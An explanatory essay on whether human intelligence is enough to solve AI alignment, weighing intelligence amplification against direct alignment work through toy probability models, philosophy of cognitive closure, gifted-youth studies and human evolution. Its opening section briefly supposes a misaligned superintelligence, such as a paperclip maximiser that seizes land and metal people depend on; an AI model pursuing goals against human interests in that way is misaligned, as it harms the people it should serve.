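# Is human intelligence enough to solve the AI alignment problem? The critical-threshold argument

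## The question and the concepts it needs

The critical-threshold argument concludes that people may not be intelligent enough to build a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for them. It starts from the observation that some problems need a minimum of intelligence. A chimpanzee will not work out calculus, however long it gets. Building a safe superintelligence may be roughly as far beyond humans as calculus is beyond chimpanzees, or it may be an ordinary hard problem that able people can solve in a few decades. The question is whether the most capable people alive could work out how to build a good superintelligence before somebody builds one of any kind.

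The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed the argument in a 2011 post on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. Luke Muehlhauser examined the argument and doubted it in a post of 27 September 2013, part of the series *AI Risk and Opportunity*. At the time he headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the alignment problem. The most abstract form of the argument, which is about probabilities, appeared in a comment thread under an August 2016 post about brain emulation.

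### Aligned and misaligned AI

A superintelligent AI is a system that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. In this argument, an aligned AI is a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for humanity because its builders intended them to be. A misaligned AI is a superintelligent AI whose goals conflict with human interests. Older texts call these Friendly AI (FAI) and unfriendly AI (UFAI). A misaligned AI need not be hostile. In the standard example, its only goal is to make paperclips, and the land and metal that people depend on are useful for making them.

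The phrase "on purpose" is needed partly because a superintelligence that turned out harmless by luck would be no evidence that humans could solve the problem. There is also reason to think such luck would be rare. A commenter on *The genie knows but doesn't care*, a LessWrong post on the difference between understanding people's wishes and sharing them, wrote that being Friendly is "of instrumental value to barely any goals". More computing power and money help with almost any goal, so one can expect very different AIs to acquire both. Concern for human welfare helps with few goals unless it is already one of them, so the builders have to put it there, which requires knowing how.

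The builders of AI may also have to get alignment right early. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to the statistician I. J. Good, writing in 1965. In such an explosion, machines more intelligent than humans design machines more intelligent still, and each generation repeats the step. If that happens quickly, a mistake in the goals of the first generation could pass to its successors before anyone corrects it. People usually solve hard engineering problems by failing several times first, and an intelligence explosion might not allow that. This is one reason to think alignment could demand more of its builders than other technologies have, though the reason is weaker if progress past the human level turns out to be slow.

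### Three positions on one scale

The argument treats intelligence, meaning whatever ability matters for the research in question, as a position on a scale. The scale must extend beyond the human range, since nobody has given a reason why the most intelligent human should be the most intelligent thing possible.

Forum discussions often used IQ for this. Dai's example was that if building an aligned AI required at least ten people with an IQ of 200, there would be little point in today's researchers attempting it. IQ is poorly suited to this purpose because it ranks people against other people. On the usual convention (a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15), a score of 200 should occur about once in 76 billion people, which is roughly nine times the number alive. Such a score is best read as shorthand for "more able than anyone alive".

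Three quantities sit on the scale:

- H, the human level, is the intelligence of the ablest unenhanced human researchers.
- B, the building level, is the intelligence needed to build a superintelligent AI of any kind, aligned or not.
- C, the critical level, is the intelligence below which the chance of building an aligned AI is negligible.

Sufficiency is the claim that H is at least as high as C. If it is true, human researchers have a serious chance of solving alignment, but they could still fail because they run out of time, get careless, or lose a race to someone who never tried to align anything. If it is false, unenhanced researchers cannot rescue the project by being more careful.

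C cannot lie below B, because anyone able to build an aligned superintelligence is able to build a superintelligence. If we ignore exact ties, that leaves three possible orders.

| Order on the scale | What unenhanced researchers could build |
|---|---|
| H below B, B at or below C | No superintelligent AI at all |
| B below H, H below C | A misaligned AI, but an aligned one only with negligible chance |
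| B at or below C, C below H | Either kind, depending on time, effort and care |

The middle row describes the situation that worries people. Muehlhauser put numbers on a version of it before rejecting it: perhaps only a large team with IQs above 200 could build an aligned AI, while a field of people with IQs between 130 and 170 could build a misaligned one through trial and error, given a few more decades and a lot of computing power. Dai suspected that humanity is in something like this position, because humans seem only just able to build any superintelligence and aligning one probably takes more ability.

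C also depends on how much of the work humans must do themselves. *So You Want to Save the World*, an overview of open problems in the field, lists as unknown which problems biological humans must solve and which they could leave to a successful aligned AI. C might be very high if people had to settle what is good for humanity, state it precisely enough for a machine, and make sure that the machine keeps to it while rewriting itself. But they might need only an AI that roughly respects its users' intentions and does not improve itself too fast, which they could then put to work on the rest. Someone in the discussion of *The genie knows but doesn't care* raised that possibility, without being sure of having understood its supporters. In that case, C is the level needed to build the first AI, plus whatever it takes to tell good help from bad. That could be a good deal lower, but it is not obviously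 low, because an AI that only roughly respects its users' intentions is a risky assistant for specifying them exactly.

### "IA first" or "AI first"

The question arose from a practical choice about whether to develop superintelligent AI or intelligence amplification (IA) first. IA means making people more intelligent by genetic, medical or technical means. Dai had in mind cloning exceptionally able people, selecting embryos, and using drugs or surgery on people already alive. Posts listed on LessWrong's *Intelligence Amplification* page also discuss editing the genes of living adults.

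Whole brain emulation, which usually comes up in the same discussion, means running a detailed computer copy of a particular human brain. In principle, one would scan the brain, reproduce its structure in software, and simulate it closely enough that the copy thinks as the original did. The copy would start out no wiser than the original, but it might run faster, copy itself, and keep backups while it experimented with changes to its own workings, as LessWrong's *Whole Brain Emulation* explains. The same page reports that a study by the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, concluded that emulating a human brain would be possible before the middle of the century if technology kept improving at its existing pace and the work received enough funding.

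"IA first" is the strategy of amplifying human intelligence before building a superintelligent AI, and leaving the alignment problem to the resulting people (or emulations). "AI first" is the strategy of working directly on aligned AI with existing researchers. If H is below C, AI first almost certainly fails, and IA first is the better order even if its own prospects are poor. If H is above C, AI first has one large advantage, speed. An embryo selected today would need more than twenty years to become a researcher, and IA first would require that nobody build a misaligned AI in the meantime.

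A little arithmetic makes the trade-off easier to see. Let *p* be the probability that sufficiency holds, and *a* the chance that AI first succeeds if it does. If sufficiency fails, AI first has practically no chance, so its overall chance is *p* × *a*. Let *d* be the probability that no misaligned AI appears before the amplified researchers are ready, and *b* the chance that they then succeed. The overall chance of IA first is *d* × *b*. AI first is the better bet when

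*p* > (*d* × *b*) / *a*.

With the invented values *a* = 0.4, *d* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6, IA first succeeds with probability 0.12, and the break-even value of *p* is 0.3. Someone who gives sufficiency a 50% chance should prefer AI first, which then succeeds with probability 0.20. Someone who gives it a 10% chance should prefer IA first, because the probability for AI first drops to 0.04, a third of that for IA first. If the delay is harder to secure, with *d* = 0.05, the break-even value falls to 0.075, and even the second person should switch to AI first. The choice therefore depends on doubt about whether the delay can be secured as well as doubt about human ability.

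Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued for putting AI before human enhancement in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). His argument rests mainly on the second doubt. He compared enhancing a human brain to enlarging a bird, and building an AI to building a jumbo jet. The jet may be the easier project, and if AI is easier too, waiting for enhanced humans could be fatal. If AI is much harder than enhancement, the enhanced humans will arrive first anyway, and early work on alignment will have done no harm. On this view, holding back from alignment work would help in only a small range of cases. He did not claim much confidence that AI is easier than enhancement, and said he might change jobs if somebody found an enhancement technique that was easier, safer and powerful enough.

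Dai's reply disputed the claim of "no harm". Suppose that misaligned AI is about as difficult as amplification and that aligned AI is much more difficult than either. Then an attempt at aligned AI draws talent and money away from amplification, and its results may leak to people who care less about safety. The builders might also produce a misaligned AI by accident. In the arithmetic above, working on AI first can lower *d* for everybody. This is a real gap in Yudkowsky's case, but its importance depends on how far C lies above B, which neither of them could measure.

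Dai also supposed that the risk of accidentally building a misaligned AI follows an upside-down U as the builders' intelligence increases. People far below B cannot build anything dangerous of this sort, people far above C would mostly get it right or see that they should not try, and the risk peaks somewhere in between. If so, a modest boost to people below the peak would increase the risk. An IA-first strategy therefore needs either a boost large enough to take people past the dangerous range or enhanced people who recognise that they are still in it.

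MIRI turned towards direct technical work at the beginning of 2013. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a speaker from the institute gave two reasons: someone had to start making technical progress because no one else would, and certain strategic insights would probably come only from doing the research. The second reason also bears on whether human intelligence is enough, since one way to find out whether a problem is beyond a group of people is to have them try it, provided that trying is not too dangerous.

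### Priors and the principle of indifference

We have no measurement of C, so we have to estimate how likely its various levels are. The argument uses three ideas from probability theory to do this.

A prior is the probability that someone gives to a possibility before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. Conditioning updates the prior by removing the possibilities that the evidence excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest in proportion until they again add up to one. The principle of indifference is a rule for choosing priors that gives all possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another.

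Suppose that somebody rolls a die behind a screen, and that an onlooker has no reason to expect one face more than another. By the principle of indifference each face gets a prior of 1/6. The person behind the screen then announces, truthfully, that the number is even. That strikes out one, three and five. The remaining faces had 1/6 each, or 1/2 together, so the probability of a six is now

P(six | even) = (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3.

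In the threshold argument, the possible levels of C correspond to the faces, and the fact that alignment is still unsolved corresponds to the announcement. That fact is evidence against alignment being very easy for beings like us.

The weak point is the list of possibilities. Someone who lists a die's outcomes as "six" and "not six", and is indifferent between the two, gets a prior of 1/2 for a six instead of 1/6. A die's six matching faces show which list is sensible, but the difficulty of alignment has no comparable feature to settle the choice. In the 2016 exchange, one participant had apparently been considering difficulty alone. The other proposed being indifferent over pairs of problem difficulty and human intelligence, and concluded that it would be a rather fortunate coincidence if human intelligence were enough.

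## What a critical intelligence level would be, and whether time and numbers can replace it

The definition of C doesn't specify whose chance of building an aligned AI has to be negligible, or over what period. Ten thousand people working for a century may have a good chance even if one person working for a year has almost none, so nobody can place C on the scale without specifying how many people are working on the problem and for how long.

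### Hard and soft thresholds

Imagine a graph with intelligence along the bottom. The height of the curve is the chance that one researcher at that level solves the problem in one year of work. From here on *p* stands for this chance. (In the arithmetic on IA first and AI first it stood for the probability of sufficiency.)

With a hard threshold, the curve is zero everywhere below C and rises only above it. With a soft threshold, it falls steeply below C but never reaches zero. Calculus for chimpanzees looks like the hard case, since nobody thinks that even one chimpanzee in a billion would manage it. A weak chess player facing a strong one is closer to the soft case, because the strong player sometimes blunders and the weak player will eventually win if they play enough games.

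For one researcher in one year, a chance of one in a million is as good as none. The difference appears when many people try. If all of them have the same *p* and their attempts are independent, the chance that every one of *n* researcher-years fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose *n* is 10,000, which could be a hundred researchers working for a century. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, they have about a 63% chance of success. If *p* is 1 in a million, their chance is about 1%, and they would need a million researcher-years to get back to 63%. If *p* is zero, as it is below a hard threshold, their chance is zero for any *n*. Below a soft threshold, *p* is small but still positive, so enough effort can make up for any shortage of ability.

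That difference mostly disappears in practice once there is a deadline. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that *p* drops to a tenth with each step down the intelligence scale.

| Steps below the starting level | *p* per researcher-year | Success with 10,000 researcher-years | Success with 1,000,000 researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
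| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

If a misaligned AI will arrive by some date and only a limited number of people can do the work, then *n* has a ceiling. With a ceiling of 10,000, two steps down the scale reduce the researchers' chance of success from better than even to 1%. A soft threshold therefore works like a hard one for people with a deadline, even though their chance never reaches zero.

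The table also partly answers whether numbers can replace intelligence. They can, but inefficiently. A hundred times as many researcher-years lowers C by two steps, so each step takes ten times as many people or ten times as many years. This ratio depends on how steep the curve is. If *p* only halved with each step, the same hundredfold increase would lower C by between six and seven steps. Nobody has measured the slope for alignment, so anyone who says that a bigger field would solve the problem is guessing at that slope.

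The formula also overstates the benefit of large numbers, because it treats attempts as independent. Researchers train in the same places, read the same papers, and all have human brains, so whatever stops one of them may stop all of them. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 for everybody or zero for everybody. Then 10,000 researcher-years have about a 32% chance of success. Ten times as many raise that to just under 50%, and no number of researcher-years can raise it above 50%.

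It also treats failure as harmless. Suppose instead that each researcher-year carries a chance *q* that somebody ends up with a misaligned superintelligence, after which there are no more attempts. Then even with unlimited time, the chance that an aligned AI comes first is only

*p* / (*p* + *q*).

If *q* is four times *p*, that is 20%. Hiring more researchers of the same kind makes both outcomes happen sooner but doesn't change *p* or *q*, so their ratio stays the same. More caution might lower *q*, and greater ability might raise *p*.

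### "Cannot" as the far end of "slower"

This ratio helps clarify a point from the 2016 exchange about brain emulation. One participant accepted that more intelligence speeds up alignment work more than it speeds up AI work in general. The most extreme version of this claim is that unenhanced humans cannot build an aligned AI at all, and the participant saw no reason to find it more plausible than the milder versions.

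In terms of the formula, making researchers more intelligent multiplies *p* by one factor and *q* by another. According to the milder claims, the factor for *p* is larger. If *q* starts at four times *p*, and added intelligence makes *p* six times as large and *q* twice as large, the chance that the aligned AI comes first rises from 20% to 43%. If *p* starts much smaller, say at a thousandth of *q*, the unenhanced researchers have a chance of 0.1%. This is practically the same as the middle row of the earlier table of three orders, where people can build only the misaligned kind. In the extreme case of this family, *p* = 0 and the chance is exactly zero.

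A critic who shows that alignment is not strictly impossible for humans has refuted only the most extreme version of the claim, and slightly weaker versions lead to nearly the same advice. Someone who accepts only the 20% version has reason to want more intelligent researchers but no reason to give up on the existing ones, particularly if waiting is dangerous. Because "humans are below the threshold" can describe either position, it is easy to argue for the mild version and then act on the extreme one.

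A commenter under Dai's 2011 post, who thought Dai overestimated the value of intelligence, asked him to be more definite. The commenter wanted to know whether researchers as able as John von Neumann, the mathematician the forum often used as its example of extreme talent, would at least double the chance that an AI is aligned, given that somebody builds one. Dai offered no measurement, but replied that people that able would notice if even they could not attempt the work safely, and would look for a less direct route. Such judgement would lower *q*, and Dai's claim could be true even if their *p* were hardly better than anyone else's.

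### Windmills and space shuttles

So far *p* has been constant, but in real research it changes from year to year because people write down what they find and the next generation starts from there. This was the main objection to Dai's argument in the 2011 discussion. A commenter wrote that people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and knowledge accumulates. Humans invented both windmills and space shuttles with the same brains. If they had been much less intelligent, they probably wouldn't have invented even the windmill.

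Dai asked whether there might be a level of intelligence at which a species would invent windmills and then stagnate. Inventing a windmill takes some mechanical intuition and a lot of trial and error, but a space shuttle takes higher mathematics and computers. He thought people below a certain level of intelligence could not understand these, let alone invent them.

The commenter granted that unusually able individuals had sped things up a great deal, but argued that a species whose members were all barely able to invent windmills would still eventually build a space shuttle, as long as it stumbled on something like scientific institutions and its civilisation lasted long enough. People of modest ability can learn science much as they learn a language, though they take longer and each masters less. On this view, societies leave science to the most able because that is efficient, and the others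 could do it if they had to.

A research community is far more likely to solve a hard problem if it can accumulate insights. Suppose a problem needs ten insights, and the community has a 1 in 10 chance each year of finding the next one. If it had to find all ten in the same year, its chance each year would be 1 in 10 billion. If it can keep each insight by writing it down, it needs an average of ten years for each and a hundred years for all ten.

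That works only if every insight can be stored and used separately, which is where Dai and the commenter disagree. If the species cannot grasp one of the ten insights, the other nine do not help. The same is true if an insight makes sense only to someone who has most of the others in mind at once, because a library can store insights but cannot hold them in mind for a reader. Dai's remark about higher mathematics implies that some steps are like this. The commenter's comparison with language implies that none are, or that a slow learner can always reach them in smaller steps. Neither had evidence beyond these examples, which come from humans, a species that did manage to build the space shuttle.

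A similar problem affects a remark in the 2016 discussion that humans have invented so many astounding things that they probably need only time and attention to build most of what it is possible to build. The list of human inventions leaves out anything humans were unable to invent, so it would look impressive wherever the limit was.

Because knowledge accumulates, however, C cannot be a fixed property of the problem, contrary to the original picture. Another commenter under Dai's post pointed out that people working with slightly less advanced machines will build the advanced ones, so it hardly matters that these people are genetically the same as the makers of flint axes. The axe makers could not have built a radio in any number of lifetimes, but their descendants built one with the same kind of brain. As tools and theories improve, solving a problem takes less unaided intelligence, though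 the level required might not fall far enough or soon enough.

Someone else in the discussion thought humans could comfortably build general AI in 500 years. They argued that the past 500 years had produced probability theory, utility theory and a formal theory of causes, and that another breakthrough per century would add five more. Dai's better reply was that the relevant period was a hundred years at most. If AI took longer than that, brain emulation or intelligence amplification would probably arrive first, and the choice between pursuing AI first and amplification first would no longer matter. The other person then found his view much more plausible. Another participant would have allowed 150 years, because civilisation might suffer a setback and the alternatives might be slow.

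If there is a time limit, it doesn't matter that the windmill builders would eventually succeed. The community that needs ten insights, each taking ten years on average, has about a 55% chance of finishing within a hundred years, but only a 2% to 3% chance of finishing within fifty. Cumulative projects are very sensitive to deadlines because many steps have to happen in sequence, and luck with one of them is not enough. The deadline could also be much closer than Dai's hundred years. One commenter noted that if people can build a superintelligent AI at all, economic and political pressure might lead them to build it within a few decades.

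### What one mind needs and what a society needs

The windmill dispute mixes up how much brainpower a problem demands of an individual with how hard the problem is for a society. A later discussion on the forum separated the two. One writer guessed that progress on alignment takes considerably more individual brainpower than progress on AI. Another shared the guess but thought it was little evidence of how hard alignment is for a society. The work of Newton, Maxwell and Shannon probably demanded more of the individual than helping to invent a decent steam engine or rocket. But steam engines and rockets were harder for society to produce, because they took more person-hours and probably also more frustration and more willingness to take personal risks.

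Problems differ in their entry level, which is the ability someone needs to contribute at all, and in the total effort they require. Maxwell's equations (the laws of electricity and magnetism) had a high entry level but took little effort, while rockets had a lower entry level and took an enormous amount. Money and hiring are good at supplying effort. They help much less with a high entry level, since a thousand engineers who cannot follow Maxwell's reasoning could not do his work together.

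A larger population can help a little even there, because it contains more people of exceptional intelligence. But such people quickly become rarer as scores rise. On the usual IQ scale, about one person in a million should score above 171, one in a hundred million above 184, and one in ten billion above 195. Searching a hundred times as many people therefore raises the top score by only eleven to thirteen points. Better schooling in poor countries would bring many capable people into research who are now missed, and it would be worth doing for other reasons too, but it would raise H only slightly.

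The first writer agreed with the distinction and guessed that alignment is both kinds of problem at once. If so, it needs people of rare ability and a great deal of ordinary work, and either can be missing without the other. H at or above C should then mean that enough people clear the entry level to finish the work in time. One genius above that level would not be enough if the job took 10,000 researcher-years. Evidence that alignment is taking enormous effort does not show that its entry level is high, because rockets took enormous effort too.

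### Problems closed to human minds

Philosophers have a developed account of how a hard threshold could exist. McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), argued that humans will never understand how the brain produces consciousness, although the explanation is natural. He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. Something closed to a rat's mind may be open to a monkey's, and something closed to a monkey's may be open to ours. Minds are biological products with their own biases and blind spots, so it would be odd if humans had none.

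McGinn borrows a distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who calls questions that human minds are equipped to solve "problems" and questions that systematically escape them "mysteries". A hard threshold above H would make alignment a mystery in this sense.

McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never think about atoms, so it could never explain anything whose explanation involves atoms. It could still notice such things and sense that they needed explaining, and if it were curious it would be permanently baffled. Being able to state a problem is therefore no sign of being able to solve it. People can describe an aligned superintelligence quite well, but that is very little evidence that they can build one.

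A long record of failure is also weak evidence that a problem is closed rather than very hard. McGinn calls such a history "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", because another Einstein might still find the solution. The formula for *n* attempts supports his caution. If *p* is one in a million, 10,000 researcher-years end in failure 99% of the time, compared with 100% if *p* is zero.

For that reason McGinn needs an argument specific to consciousness, and part of his argument is about introspection. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain, and he thinks that more careful introspection could never change that. Whether or not he is right, this argument does not carry over to alignment. Someone who thinks alignment is beyond human ability would have to name the faculty that humans lack, and the forum posts that proposed the threshold argument contain no attempt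 to do so.

Critics have also attacked McGinn's general thesis. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, calls it an intuition rather than an argument, which he says McGinn acknowledges, and objects that it fits intellectual history badly. McGinn's own essay gives an example of this poor fit in John Locke, who believed that humans could never have a true science of matter because our ideas of matter depend so heavily on perception. McGinn concedes that Locke now seems to have been wrong. While a problem is unsolved, even a thinker as careful as Locke is badly placed to judge whether it is closed to human understanding.

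McGinn holds that a natural solution exists and that humans cannot find it. These claims are compatible, but Demircioğlu argues in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism* that McGinn's reasons for the second conflict with the first. The threshold argument could have the same problem, because it needs aligned AI to be out of reach for us but within reach for somebody more intelligent. Suppose the reason for thinking it out of reach is that no test on a weaker system can reveal how a stronger one will behave. That reason might apply equally to builders with an IQ of 250. If it does, there is no critical level of intelligence, and making people more intelligent would not help.

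*Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, Jerry Fodor's review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, raises a related difficulty. Fodor summarizes McGinn as saying that either we are not smart enough for the mind-body problem or we are "smart in the wrong way", and adds that these may come to the same thing. But the difference matters for the choice between IA and AI. If humans are merely not smart enough, a cleverer human may succeed, but if the trouble is the kind of mind humans have, amplified people and emulated brains have it too. Running an emulation a thousand times faster would only make it reach the same limit sooner. The most radical version of the claim that humans cannot solve alignment therefore also counts against IA, the strategy that the claim usually supports.

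The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view of human limits. Physics Today's review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* gives its theme as the universality and unlimited problem-solving ability of human reason, meaning the search for good explanations. Deutsch considers an explanation good if it is hard to change without spoiling it. DYEL's podcast glossary entry *Universal explainers* makes a more careful claim about individuals, which is that any human mind can in principle understand or create any explanation that any other human mind can, given enough time and the right knowledge. On this view, people differ in speed, memory and inclination, but not in what they could eventually understand. According to Scientific American's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he expects us to solve war, global warming and consciousness, which is McGinn's own example.

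David Deutsch claims that a human capacity which evolved for other purposes turned out to be general. The easiest reply is that evolution gives us no reason to expect this. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* agrees with the astronomer Martin Rees that natural selection shaped us to reproduce, which is no reason to think we can understand black holes. Neither chimpanzees nor most people can follow quantum mechanics. This makes limits likely in general, but it is a weaker argument against Deutsch, because evolution did not shape us for calculus either and we developed it anyway.

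The LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* contains a sharper reply. If there were something humans could not think of, they would never come across it as a counterexample. We should therefore expect to feel that we can understand anything, whether or not we can. McGinn's baffled mind shows that this goes slightly too far, since a mind may partly notice something it cannot grasp, though it still could not distinguish it from an ordinary unsolved problem.

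Another commenter in that discussion criticizes the comparison with computers that makes universality attractive. A universal Turing machine, the mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, can carry out any computation, but it has unlimited memory and anyone can reprogram it completely. People have neither property. Limited memory restricts which theories a person can entertain, so the commenter concludes that a quantitative limit becomes a qualitative one. The commenter adds that AIs are finite too, though their limits may be looser. Deutsch's supporters could answer that paper and computers extend human memory almost without end. That is true for storage, but whether it is also true for understanding depends on whether a person can understand in parts what no one can hold in mind all at once, which is the same question as in the windmill dispute.

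If Deutsch is nevertheless right, human researchers would eventually solve alignment, so *p* is above zero for them, but they might not solve it within fifty years. His claim holds "given sufficient time", and a deadline removes that condition. With a *p* of one in a million, a universal explainer has only a 1% chance of success after 10,000 researcher-years. Deutsch's view therefore rules out a hard threshold but not a soft one. McGinn may be right that some problems are closed to us, but nobody has shown that alignment is one of them. In practice we need to know how high the curve is at H, while the philosophical dispute is about whether it reaches zero.

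### Whether ability still matters at the top

There is some evidence about the shape of the curve within the human range, mostly from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which its founders began in 1971 and planned to run for fifty years. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, a review, describes five cohorts totaling over 5,000 people. The study found four of the cohorts by giving children of about twelve the SAT, a test meant for students leaving high school. The fifth consists of selected American graduate students in science and engineering.

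The study is useful because it tested people early. Able students' SAT scores bunch together at the top by eighteen, but at twelve they are spread out enough to tell the students apart. This matters because the top 1% covers more than a third of the whole range of ability, as Lubinski and Benbow, who direct SMPY, point out in *Intellectual Precocity* (2021). They wanted to test a popular belief that ability stops mattering above a certain point. Psychologists call that point a threshold, but it is nearly the reverse of the critical level, which is a minimum.

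They divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability, into quarters by their SAT scores at age thirteen and followed up more than 25 years later. They looked at uncommon outcomes: a doctorate (held by under 2% of the general population), a patent (1%), a refereed scientific publication or a literary publication (under 1% each), and an income in the top 5%. The lowest quarter did much better than the general population on these measures and the highest quarter did better still, with no sign that ability stopped mattering within the top 1%.

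Admission to better graduate programmes does not seem to fully explain the highest scorers' later achievements. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) compared people with the same highest degree, using database searches for the patents and scientific publications of 1,586 participants, 1,006 of them men. At each level (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), the share with at least one patent or publication rose with the mathematics score from before age 13. Lubinski and Benbow report similar findings when researchers also account for the standing of the university.

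The study also followed 320 people who, as children, had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning on a single test, and Duke University followed 259 more. In the SMPY group, 44% earned a doctorate and 15% held a patent, compared with 37% and 9% in the Duke group.

The size of the advantage within the gifted population is less clear. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, followed two cohorts from the top 1% for four decades and found that 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. In the far more selective groups, 7.5% of SMPY participants and 4.3% of Duke participants had tenure at a research-intensive university. The definitions may differ, and the comparison probably understates the more selective groups' lead because they had about ten fewer years to get tenure. Even so, when measured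 by tenure, *p* seems to rise gently towards the top, with no sign of a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

However, tenure is a poor stand-in for solving a hard problem. Candidates compete for a limited number of university posts, so a slightly abler person may win one even though the person who lost could have done the work. Patents are better in this respect, but most are for things that several people could have invented. The children who scored highest may also have had more interest in mathematics or more support at home, which would account for some of the difference.

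The more basic limitation is that SMPY measures success at things people do succeed at, each with a known rate in the general population. For a problem that nobody has solved, the highest and lowest quarters both have a success rate of zero, so comparing them cannot show whether the critical level lies just above the best of them or far out of reach. The results do make it reasonable to expect that people more able than anyone now alive would achieve more, because nothing in the data suggests that the curve flattens before H. How much more they would achieve on alignment depends on how steep the curve is for that problem, which cannot be estimated from data on patents and professorships.

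## Why humans may be only just intelligent enough for technology

The studies of gifted children compare people only with one another, but human intelligence can also be compared with the minimum a species needs to start a technological civilisation. According to an argument from evolution, humans are only a little above that minimum.

Our ancestors' intelligence rose over millions of years. For nearly all of that time, they could not keep adding to their tools and knowledge and pass the additions on. Once some of their descendants could, they went from the first farms to spacecraft in about ten thousand years. Genetic evolution is too slow to have changed them much in that time, so people today should be about as intelligent as the first people who could accumulate knowledge this way. Those people were only just intelligent enough to do it, because their own ancestors had not been.

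The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He added that we fill that niche because we got there first, not because we are especially well adapted to it. A LessWrong commenter applied the same argument to a species' smartest members, saying that we should expect to be about as stupid as a species can be while still having some members able to transform the world.

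How far a species ends up above the line depends on two things:

distance above the line = (rate of increase × time since the crossing) + size of the step that crossed it.

The argument works only if both parts are small.

### How much time evolution has had

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape in the human line, and *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. The table compares possible dates for the crossing with this five-million-year total. It uses an assumed 29 years per generation, the figure Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) use for the past 18,000 years in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*. The date for the first modern humans comes from Technology Networks' *Natural Selection Shaped Modern Human Genomes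 More Than Previously Thought*.

| If the crossing came with | Years ago | Generations since | Share of the five million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start of farming | 10,000 | 345 | 0.2% |
| The first modern humans | 300,000 | 10,300 | 6% |
| *Homo erectus* | 1,800,000 | 62,000 | 36% |

The last column shows how much of the rise in intelligence since *Australopithecus* came after humans crossed the threshold for technology, assuming a steady rate. If they crossed it when farming began, the share is one five-hundredth. Yudkowsky reads the fossils as showing that brain size grew steadily or slightly faster towards the end, so the true shares may be a little higher.

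The genetics of new mutations points the same way. A new gene starts as a single copy in one person. If it raises its carriers' average number of surviving offspring by a fraction *s*, it has a chance of about 2*s* of ever spreading to a whole population of *N* people, and when it does spread, it takes about

2 ln(*N*) / *s* generations.

In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 875 generations, or about 25,000 years, to spread through 500,000 people, and 94% of such genes die out first. A gene would need an advantage of about 7.6% to have spread completely since the start of farming. Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly acted, and the median advantage there was 0.86%. A new gene with that advantage would take nearly 90,000 years to spread. Humans are therefore very unlikely to have acquired any new mental equipment since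 they began to farm.

The evolutionary step that took our ancestors past the threshold was probably small too, though its size is harder to estimate. A gene that is useful only in combination with another can't spread until the other is common, so evolution has to build complicated organs one layer at a time. Yudkowsky notes that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and presumably many small adjustments. A species that had gone far past the threshold in one step would be more likely to have a largely new organ.

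One could object that the last step to human-level intelligence may have been a freak event, and that we would not know, because only a species that had taken it could ask the question. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, a LessWrong post, explains why our own existence is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Chimpanzees don't help, since they share most of our evolutionary history. Dolphins and octopuses are better evidence because their lines separated from ours long ago. They suggest that evolution can reach a dolphin's level fairly easily, but the step from there to human level might be extremely rare.

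Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt that the rare step came so late. If many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock takes ten or a hundred hours on average, a lucky few will open all five. Those few will have opened the locks at fairly even intervals, even if some locks are much harder than others. Very improbable steps toward intelligence should likewise be spread over the billions of years of life on Earth, so one is unlikely to fall in the few million years since *Australopithecus*.

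### Recent selection on intelligence

The formula for new genes doesn't limit how fast selection can change a population by making existing variants more common. When thousands of variants each shift slightly in frequency, a trait can change a good deal in a few hundred generations. A new study from the laboratory of the Harvard geneticist David Reich challenges the view that little of this happened in recent human history. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, Reich describes that as the mainstream view of the past several decades.

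Akbari, Reich and colleagues analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people in Europe and the Near East. They tested whether each genetic variant had become steadily more or less common, beyond what migration and chance would explain. They then combined the variants associated with higher intelligence-test scores today into a single predictor. It rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, mostly before about 2,000 years ago. The podcast's introduction rounds this up to "roughly a full standard deviation".

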